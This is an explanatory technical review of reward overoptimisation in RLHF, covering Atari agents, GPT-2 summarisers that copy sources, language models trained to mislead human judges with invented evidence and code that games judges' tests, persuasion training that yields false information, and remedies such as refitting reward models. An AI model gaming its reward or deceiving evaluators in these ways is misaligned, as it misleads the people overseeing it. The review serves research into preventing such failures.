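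The researchers attributed this to distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. In Pong, this may happen because an untrained agent misses most balls and almost never scores, so the early comparisons contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. An endless rally would then be close to the best possible behaviour under the predicted reward. This failure is milder than the lunging robot's, because the reward model underrates something good instead of overrating something bad. It happened only in some runs, so it shows that offline collection can fail this way but not how often.

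In the second experiment, from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, agents learned nine games from human demonstrations and comparisons, over 50 million steps and with up to 6,800 simulated labels. The researchers refitted the reward model every 100,000 steps. For each game, they then took a reward model that had already worked, from the most successful full-schedule run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

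The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with live feedback, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. With live feedback, the researchers sometimes saw the same pattern for a while, especially when labels were noisy, but the agents recovered. They found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. Their explanation is that, during live training, an exploit appears in the clips as soon as the agent uses it often, and the labeller can then judge it unfavourably.

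The frozen reward models had plenty of labels, many from late in training, when the first agent was playing well. But those labels covered only what the first agent did. A new agent explores differently and can reach loopholes that the first one didn't. Some of these loopholes probably come from badly timed rewards. The reward models tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and the paper attributes exploits to this in games where an agent can take advantage of the timing errors. For example, if the predicted reward arrives just before the agent picks up a treasure, the agent might approach the treasure repeatedly without picking it up.

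The other six games didn't collapse like this, and a similar test on walking robots by Metcalf and colleagues showed only modest losses. So an outdated reward model isn't always exploitable. The experiment's conclusion about live feedback also depends on a labeller that always has access to the game score.

### When labellers reward the wrong thing

Human labellers sometimes want something different from the game's designers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that in Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Labelling throughout these runs didn't prevent these problems,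 because the reward model was learning the preferences expressed in the labeller's answers.

In the best-known case, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although nothing in its design required copying.

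Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they also preferred a baseline that needs no training, the source's first three sentences, to the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time.

The researchers offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with six of each before training, so the policy had learned something useful. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a summary is good, and some labellers seem to have done only that.

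The labellers compared summaries throughout training, so they saw plenty of copied ones, and they kept choosing them. Missing labels were therefore not the problem. Collecting comparisons during training may even have made the problem worse, because it left the researchers less time to check the labellers' work.

Comparing labellers with one another won't necessarily reveal a shortcut like this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who label under the same conditions may make the same errors, which then pass quality checks based on agreement. An appendix to the summarisation paper contains a hint of this. Given four Reddit summaries, two labellers chose the same one 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a labeller and a researcher 38%. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern, but the margins of error are wide and the main text gives a different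 figure for agreement between researchers and labellers.

Copying is easy to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that are harder to see. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge 250 items from each model before and after training. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The question-answering experiments used reward models fitted to human judgements. There was too little human data to do this for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the judges worked.

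| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while accuracy barely changed. The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence for them. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. On one problem, its program passed only 27% of the full test suite while the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the judges' tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the models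 misled people far less. The flawed reward therefore probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study's reward models stayed fixed, so it doesn't directly show what effect fresh labels would have had. But if judges accept 65% to 70% of an agent's wrong answers, more of their judgements of those answers would confirm the errors than correct them. Comparisons might work somewhat better than these yes-or-no verdicts, because a labeller who sees a right answer next to a wrong one can check them against each other.

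Other research finds similar effects with different rewards. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, and the use of weasel words on a set of political questions by about 10%. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewards a model only for changing a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the belief shift one model achieved rose from 0.37 to 0.86, and the rate of false information was nearly 100% by the hundredth training step.

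According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases agreement with a user's false beliefs when agreeable responses are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring responses. The same condition seems to apply to copying, because GPT-2 sometimes copied before training and scored well when it did. A developer could sample responses before training and check what the highest-scoring ones have in common to see what training might amplify.

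### How far predicted and true reward come apart

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised further against a fixed reward model. Their labeller was the large "gold" reward model described earlier. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies.

They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and involves no training. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

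$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimisation erodes them, with separate values for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true reward for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. By $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone, although the predicted reward has kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

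Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't help. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

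The formulas assume that the reward model never changes. The labels also contained no mistakes, so the curves cover missing labels and weak reward models but not labellers who reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the rise and fall than for the logarithm in the formula.

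Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

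$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind it is simple. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so gains from selection grow very slowly. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so even perfect knowledge of all of them can't beat choosing the best of $2M$.

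Labels therefore have steeply diminishing returns in this model. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 37%, from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence allowed to a policy should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller allowance wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

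Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic rules, although the square root fit better for the larger reward models. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

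This is good evidence for diminishing returns, but from a narrow setting. The experiments involved no policy training or human labels, and all the comparisons came from a fixed starting policy. The bound gives the best achievable gain and doesn't describe the fall after the peak, so it supplements the 2022 curves. Neither set of formulas was fitted to a loop in which new comparisons keep updating the reward model.

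### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive text without this penalty, the policy produced meaningless strings such as "easily easily easily!" that scored well.

The protection the penalty gives depends on its weight, $\beta$. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its predicted reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if behaviours A and B have predicted rewards of 1 and 2, this policy multiplies A's original probability by $e^{1/\beta}$ and B's, which is 0.01%, by $e^{2/\beta}$ before rescaling.

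| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of B under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% |

A strong penalty keeps B rare, while a weak one barely slows its rise. The table would be the same if B really were better than A, because the penalty depends only on how much probabilities have changed. It therefore holds back real improvements as much as exploits.

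Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward, but the penalised ones had a higher predicted reward. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, and it does seem to. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With an entropy bonus instead, a 2.8-billion-parameter model quickly overoptimised at any learning rate above $10^{-7}$. KL divergence was also an unreliable warning sign, since a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse at values where this one severely overoptimised.

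The penalty's protection is also limited in theory. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are independent of true reward and light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially with their size, loosening the penalty can raise true reward without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, a policy can get enormous predicted reward while staying almost identical to the starting policy.

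Suppose one response in a million has a predicted reward that is a million points too high. A policy that gives this response 0.1% of the time gains about 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006, because the other 99.9% of its responses are unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models and found scores that appeared light-tailed. They also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using that text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13. So this failure doesn't look like a practical danger for reward models of that kind. But the reassuring part of the theory assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt.

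The KL penalty is weakest against errors that are already common in the starting policy. If training raises a behaviour's probability from 5% to nearly 100%, the KL divergence is about $\log 20$, or 3. With the weight of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, this subtracts 0.3 from the reward, on a scale where the starting policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The policy in those runs ended up copying even though the penalty was active throughout.

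The penalty also doesn't correct a reward that points in the wrong direction. During the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the policy was still held close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

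## What retraining on new comparisons repairs

When an agent exploits an outdated reward model, the usual remedy is to have labellers compare its latest behaviour and refit the reward model on their answers. The claim that this removes exploitation could mean that the current agent improves, that the reward model becomes accurate in general and could train any agent, or that exploitation ends, so that further training no longer lowers the true reward. Experiments support the first. Results on general accuracy are mixed, and in the most direct test exploitation shrank but didn't end.

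New comparisons supply missing labels, but they can't fix a reward model that is too weak or labellers who prefer the wrong thing.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the most direct test. They used periodic collection with four rounds, each consisting of these steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
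2. A simulated labeller, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters trains on the comparisons. It starts from the same pretrained network in every round.
4. A policy with 410 million parameters trains on the predicted reward for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from its starting point. Every 300 steps, the researchers measured predicted and true reward on 2,000 new prompts. They ran almost every version eight times.

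In the first round, the true reward collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. (For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9.) Later rounds can reuse earlier comparisons, reward models and policies, and Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of doing so.

| Reused from earlier rounds | Options | Result after four rounds |
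|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest 1,000 only; 1,000 sampled from all rounds; all 4,000 | All 4,000 gave the highest true reward |
| Reward models | Newest only; mean score; lowest score; averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter models |
| Policies | Restart from the original; continue from the latest; start in between | Restarting was the most reliable |

New comparisons help even when the total number stays the same. A reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons differs from the first-round model in one important way, which is the behaviour the labeller saw. Both models have the same amount of data, and their policies start from the same point. With the newest comparisons, though, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

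Pooling all 4,000 comparisons worked better still, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Most of that extra gain probably comes from quantity, because 1,000 comparisons sampled from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 also crosses the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, so it should help a lot. The main experiments don't include a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy, which would show how much collecting comparisons in rounds adds over collecting the same number at once.

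An alternative to pooling comparisons is to combine the reward models from all rounds by taking their mean or lowest score. This worked substantially better with 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and came close to pooling by the fourth round. But it requires every reward model to score every response during policy training. Pooling avoids this, although each refit takes longer than the last.

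Most versions gained little after the third round, which is unsurprising because the second round doubles the pool of labels and the fourth adds only a third. Some overoptimisation also remained in every version. Wolf and colleagues checked for it by comparing the whole distributions of predicted and true rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions grew further apart again once the policy had moved far enough. Averages can hide this because the most important errors are among the highest scores.

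In theory, repeated refitting could settle on a stable reward model, which stays the same when researchers refit it on the behaviour it has just produced. This happens under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in behaviour. PPO training doesn't guarantee this. A stable reward model could also still be wrong. If labellers always prefer copied summaries, the reward model will keep rewarding copying after each refit.

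### Keeping or dropping old labels

Pooling is closer than it looks to the design of the 2017 Atari system, which used only the latest 3,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues slowed the supply of labels during training, to balance having a good reward model at the start against adapting it later. If a run lasted 50 million frames and collected 5,000 labels after the initial 500, the latest 3,000 at the end would date back to about frame 8 million, so the system would have dropped only labels from roughly the first sixth of training. Wolf and colleagues' pool never exceeded 4,000 labels, so their result doesn't show that pooling works as well with hundreds of thousands.

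A large pool of labels can delay the effect of new ones. The Atari system went through one label per ten agent steps, so a pass through 3,000 labels took about 30,000 steps. With 100,000 labels, a pass would take a million steps, and the agent could exploit an error for much of that time before a new label had any effect.

Old labels also dilute new ones when the reward model can't fit both. Suppose a very simple reward model can only add a fixed reward for each extra unit of length. In 3,000 early comparisons of short answers, the longer one wins 90% of the time. Training then makes the answers longer until they are full of padding, and in 1,000 new comparisons the longer one wins only 20% of the time. If the two answers in each pair differ by one unit, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these results:

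| Labels used | Longer answer wins | Fitted reward per unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Early 3,000 | 90% | +2.20 |
| All 4,000 | 72.5% | +0.97 |
| New 1,000 | 20% | −1.39 |

A reward model trained on all the labels still rewards padding, while one trained on only the new labels penalises length everywhere, so a policy that restarts from short answers will make them even shorter. A more flexible reward model could learn that length helps up to a point. The old labels would then be useful, because they cover the short answers that a restarted policy produces first.

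Dropping old labels can let an old exploit return. Suppose labellers mark down a robot's lunges early in training and the robot stops lunging. Later clips contain no lunges, so once the early labels are dropped, no remaining data keeps the score for lunging low. A reward model that keeps its parameters between updates may forget this gradually. One that trains from the same pretrained network each time, like those of Wolf and colleagues, will have no information about lunges and may overrate them again. This prediction is based on how the fitting works, not on an observed result, but it is a good reason to keep some labels from every stage of training, even if the newest ones get extra weight.

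### Recovering an overoptimised policy

A corrected reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the previous reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy in each round, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted from the original policy improved every round, even though comparisons were sampled the same way.

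The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, which left the policy with little exploration. The new comparisons may also be less informative, because a labeller has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical responses.

They also tried starting each round between the previous round's first and last policies. If $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ are the parameters of those two policies, the next round starts from

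$$(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 continues from the latest policy, and a smaller value undoes part of the previous round's training. On average, this version improved steadily, and it did much better with the larger reward model. It couldn't repair the runs that had overoptimised most severely, and after four rounds it still performed worse than restarting.

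Restarting also has a drawback, since the policy can never build on more than one round of training. The 2017 system and its Atari follow-up didn't restart their agents, and with live feedback the follow-up's agents usually recovered from temporary exploitation. The difference may be that the follow-up could correct an exploit sooner, when the agent had less to unlearn. It refitted its reward model about 500 times per run, while Wolf and colleagues refitted theirs only three times after the first round.

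### Training a new agent on the finished reward model

Training a new agent on a frozen reward model tests whether the reward model is accurate beyond the first agent's behaviour. This training failed badly in three of the nine games in the Atari follow-up. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions that make such failures more likely.

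Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they ran the whole loop ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model.

With more training between rounds, the original agent ran better but the new agents ran worse. In an 8-million-step run, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour, because the agent had become good at running before labellers saw much of it. In a 1-million-step run, the clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues think the reward model from the longer run fitted good running too closely and gave poor guidance to a new agent that was still flailing.

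If old labels are dropped rather than pooled with new ones, the remaining labels may cover mostly good behaviour as the agent improves, much like the comparisons from the 8-million-step run. McKinney and colleagues didn't test this, and they found no significant effect of longer training in a small grid world, so the risk may depend on the task.

New agents can also fail by finding something that the reward model overrates. McKinney and colleagues studied this in a grid world with two rooms joined by a small doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents usually stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places in it. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero.

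Averaging five reward models fixed this, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of its size for a single model, so an unvisited place is less likely to score higher than the inner room. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

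Results are better in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which starts from a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it. In one of its tasks, the hand-written reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join. The method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats these steps:

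1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Have a simulated labeller compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Refit a network whose output is added to the hand-written reward as a correction.

The network minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus two penalties. The first keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly. The second keeps the correction near zero for the better trajectory in pairs that the hand-written reward ranked wrongly. If the better trajectory scores 3 and the worse one 5, the network could raise the 3 or lower the 5, and the second penalty makes it more likely to lower the 5. This suits exploitation, where the wrong score is usually too high.

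Removing the penalties caused a different failure in a grid world where the agent should water all the tomatoes but the reference policy waters only some. Early on, the labeller usually preferred the reference policy's trajectories, so the network raised the reward for whatever that policy did. The agent learned to water the same few tomatoes and stopped exploring the rest.

The researchers then trained new policies on the finished rewards for three of the tasks. The new policies were nearly optimal at controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Longer training either helped or made no difference in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, it eventually lowered the true reward, so the finished reward for that task was not accurate in general. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for about as long as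 the policies used during the repair.

Part of the method's success probably comes from the hand-written reward, which gives sensible scores in many situations that no labeller has seen. When the researchers replaced this reward with a randomly initialised network in the tomato task, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance. All the labels in these experiments were simulated.

The paper also proves that if the policy stays the same after a refit, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes, prefers the trajectory with smaller losses compared with the best possible actions, and compares every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies. This result rules out serious exploitation, but the policy can still miss better actions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has four actions and settles on one that beats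 the reference policy's choice. It never tries another action that is better still, because every new comparison agrees with the current reward.

### Refitting without new labels

New labels cost money and time, so some researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date with the comparisons they already have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for data from the wrong distribution. A comparison counts for more in the refit if the current policy $\pi$ is more likely than the starting policy $\rho$ to produce its two responses:

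$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If one response has become three times as probable and the other half as probable, the weight is 1.5. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a limit on the weights, the refitted reward model predicts preferences between the current policy's responses as well as any reward model of its kind can. Ordinary fitting has no such guarantee, because a limited reward model will fit the starting policy's responses well at the expense of the current policy's.

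The weights can become extreme. In the earlier robot example, the starting policy lunged 0.01% of the time and otherwise hopped. If training raises lunging to 50%, a comparison of a hop with a lunge has a weight of about 2,500, and a comparison of two hops has a weight of 0.25. Among 10,000 comparisons, about two would include a lunge, and those two would have two-thirds of the total weight. One wrong answer could then decide what the agent learns. Among 500 comparisons, there would probably be no lunges to give more weight to, so weighting could not correct the problem.

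In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore shrank the weights towards 1. In their main settings, no weight can exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less probable still has a weight of 0.986. The full method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with these weights, makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, resets the critic and repeats.

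On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The method also beat ordinary training with larger policies, and it took only about a fifth more computing time. A separate set of single runs shows which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Win rate |
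|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Critic reset, original reward model | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced about two-thirds of the gain without any change to the reward model. The remaining four points come from one run per version, and in the main experiment repeated runs of the same version had standard deviations of two to three points. The weights were all so close to 1 that it isn't clear they caused even this part of the gain. Testing a version that refitted the reward model without weights would have helped to settle this. The best evidence for the weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and no shrinking, where the method came close to the best policy in three stages while ordinary PPO stalled.

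Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from a different symptom of distribution shift. As training continues, the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses from the current policy, so the agent gets less guidance. Their method refits the reward model by repeating four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and measure how far apart their scores are.
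2. Change the reward model's parameters slightly to spread those scores further.
3. With the changed parameters, compute the usual loss on a batch of the original comparisons.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the parameters from before the change.

In effect, an original comparison counts for more if learning from it also helps separate the scores of the new responses. But nobody has compared the new responses, so their scores may spread in the wrong direction. If the reward model slightly prefers padded answers, a wider spread could strengthen that preference.

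The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for several rounds with no new comparisons. This is how often people preferred its responses to those of the starting policy:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so any one of the final drops could be chance. But the drop occurred in all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern. The predicted reward was still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed people or GPT-4 to find the best round. They also used that round when comparing the method with ordinary PPO, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

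A third approach creates artificial labels from the policy's own responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then sample ten responses to each prompt from that policy. A program groups the responses by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the program labels its highest-scoring response as preferred and a random response from another group as rejected. They refit the reward model on both the human and artificial comparisons, then train a new policy from the original starting point. Another version creates no labels and instead trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what different responses to the same prompt have in common.

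When humans provided the comparisons and judged the results, the version with artificial labels beat a fixed reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the other version and 55.1% for ordinary PPO. The test had 805 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the artificial-label method themselves, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

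Artificial labels depend on the most common answer being the best one. That is often true for factual questions, where there are many ways to be wrong. This assumption is least safe once the agent has learned an exploit. If eight of ten responses repeat the same convincing error, Lang and colleagues' method will label that error as preferred.

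## The agent's influence on its own future reward

An agent's behaviour determines what the labellers compare, and their comparisons shape the reward model that later trains it. Two agents that behave differently can therefore end up with different reward models, even if they have the same labellers.

An agent can influence its future reward without anticipating that influence. In the systems described so far, training ignores how the agent's behaviour will affect the next refit of the reward model. If training included that effect, and labellers' reactions to a robot's lunges today would lower its reward tomorrow, training would penalise the lunges today. Manipulation, by contrast, changes the labeller. After enough flattery or misleading evidence, a person gives a different answer about the same behaviour. This doesn't require anticipation, since a persuasive response can win the comparison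 in which it appears.

### The policy leads and the reward model follows

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower then chooses its best response. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, treats the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. This order is a modelling choice, and Zeng and colleagues make the reward model the leader instead. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) drops the numerical reward model and works directly with preferences.

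| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The policy's parameters |
| $\phi$ | The reward model's parameters |
| $r_\phi(x,y)$ | Predicted reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ |
| $J(\theta,\phi)$ | The policy's average predicted reward, minus the KL penalty |
| $\ell(x,y;\phi)$ | The reward model's loss on one response |
| $L(\theta,\phi)$ | That loss averaged over the policy's responses, plus a term that discourages extreme parameters |
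| $\phi^*(\theta)$ | The reward model parameters that minimise $L$ for policy $\theta$ |

The leader maximises $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, the predicted reward that the policy would earn after a refit on its own behaviour. Changing $\theta$ affects $F$ directly and also through the refit, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual part}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering part}}.$$

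Here $\nabla_\theta$ and $\nabla_\phi$ are gradients with respect to the policy's parameters and the reward model's parameters, and $\top$ marks a transpose. The usual part holds the reward model fixed, as PPO does. In the steering part, $d\phi^*/d\theta$ measures how the refitted reward model changes when the policy changes, and $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how that change affects the policy's reward.

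The same result can be written as an effective reward for each response:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g^{\top} I(x,y), \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$, and it measures how sharply the loss curves around the best fit. The influence function $I(x,y)$ measures how the best-fitting parameters would move if response $y$ counted slightly more. The vector $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's responses, so it points towards parameters that would raise the policy's average score. The product $\bar g^{\top} I$ measures how much the policy's average score gains from the refit when the policy produces $y$ more often.

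A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a reward model has to give the same score to two responses whose true rewards are 1 and 5. If the policy produces each half the time, fitting by squared error gives both a score of 3, so the usual part favours neither. Producing more of the better response would raise the shared score, so the steering terms are −2 for the worse response and +2 for the better one. Adding these to the shared score gives effective rewards of 1 and 5, which match the true rewards.

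Without the steering term, the policy can exploit overrated responses, and the loop may never reach the leader's best policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan call this alignment collapse. They argue that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. This seems too strong when the labels are correct, because a comparison that exposes an overrated response lowers that response's score. In the more plausible account in their appendix, the policy has already moved on to other poorly covered responses by the time a refit corrects the first error.

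### A correction that can be computed

For a reward model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace it with the identity matrix, replace $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, and use the current reward model instead of a fully refitted one. With squared error, the corrected score is

$$r - \lambda\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $U$ is the true reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the correction. The squared gradient norm, $\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$, measures how easily training on a response moves that response's own score. They call this method foresighted policy optimisation.

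Suppose a response has a predicted reward of 8, a true reward of 5 and a squared gradient norm of 2. With a weight of 0.5, its corrected score is $8 - 0.5 \times 3 \times 2 = 5$, where 3 is the prediction error. The corrected score equals the true reward because the weight times the squared norm is 1. A larger product would push the score below 5. A response accurately scored at 6 needs no correction, so it now ranks above the first response instead of below it. The correction raises the score of an underrated response in the same way.

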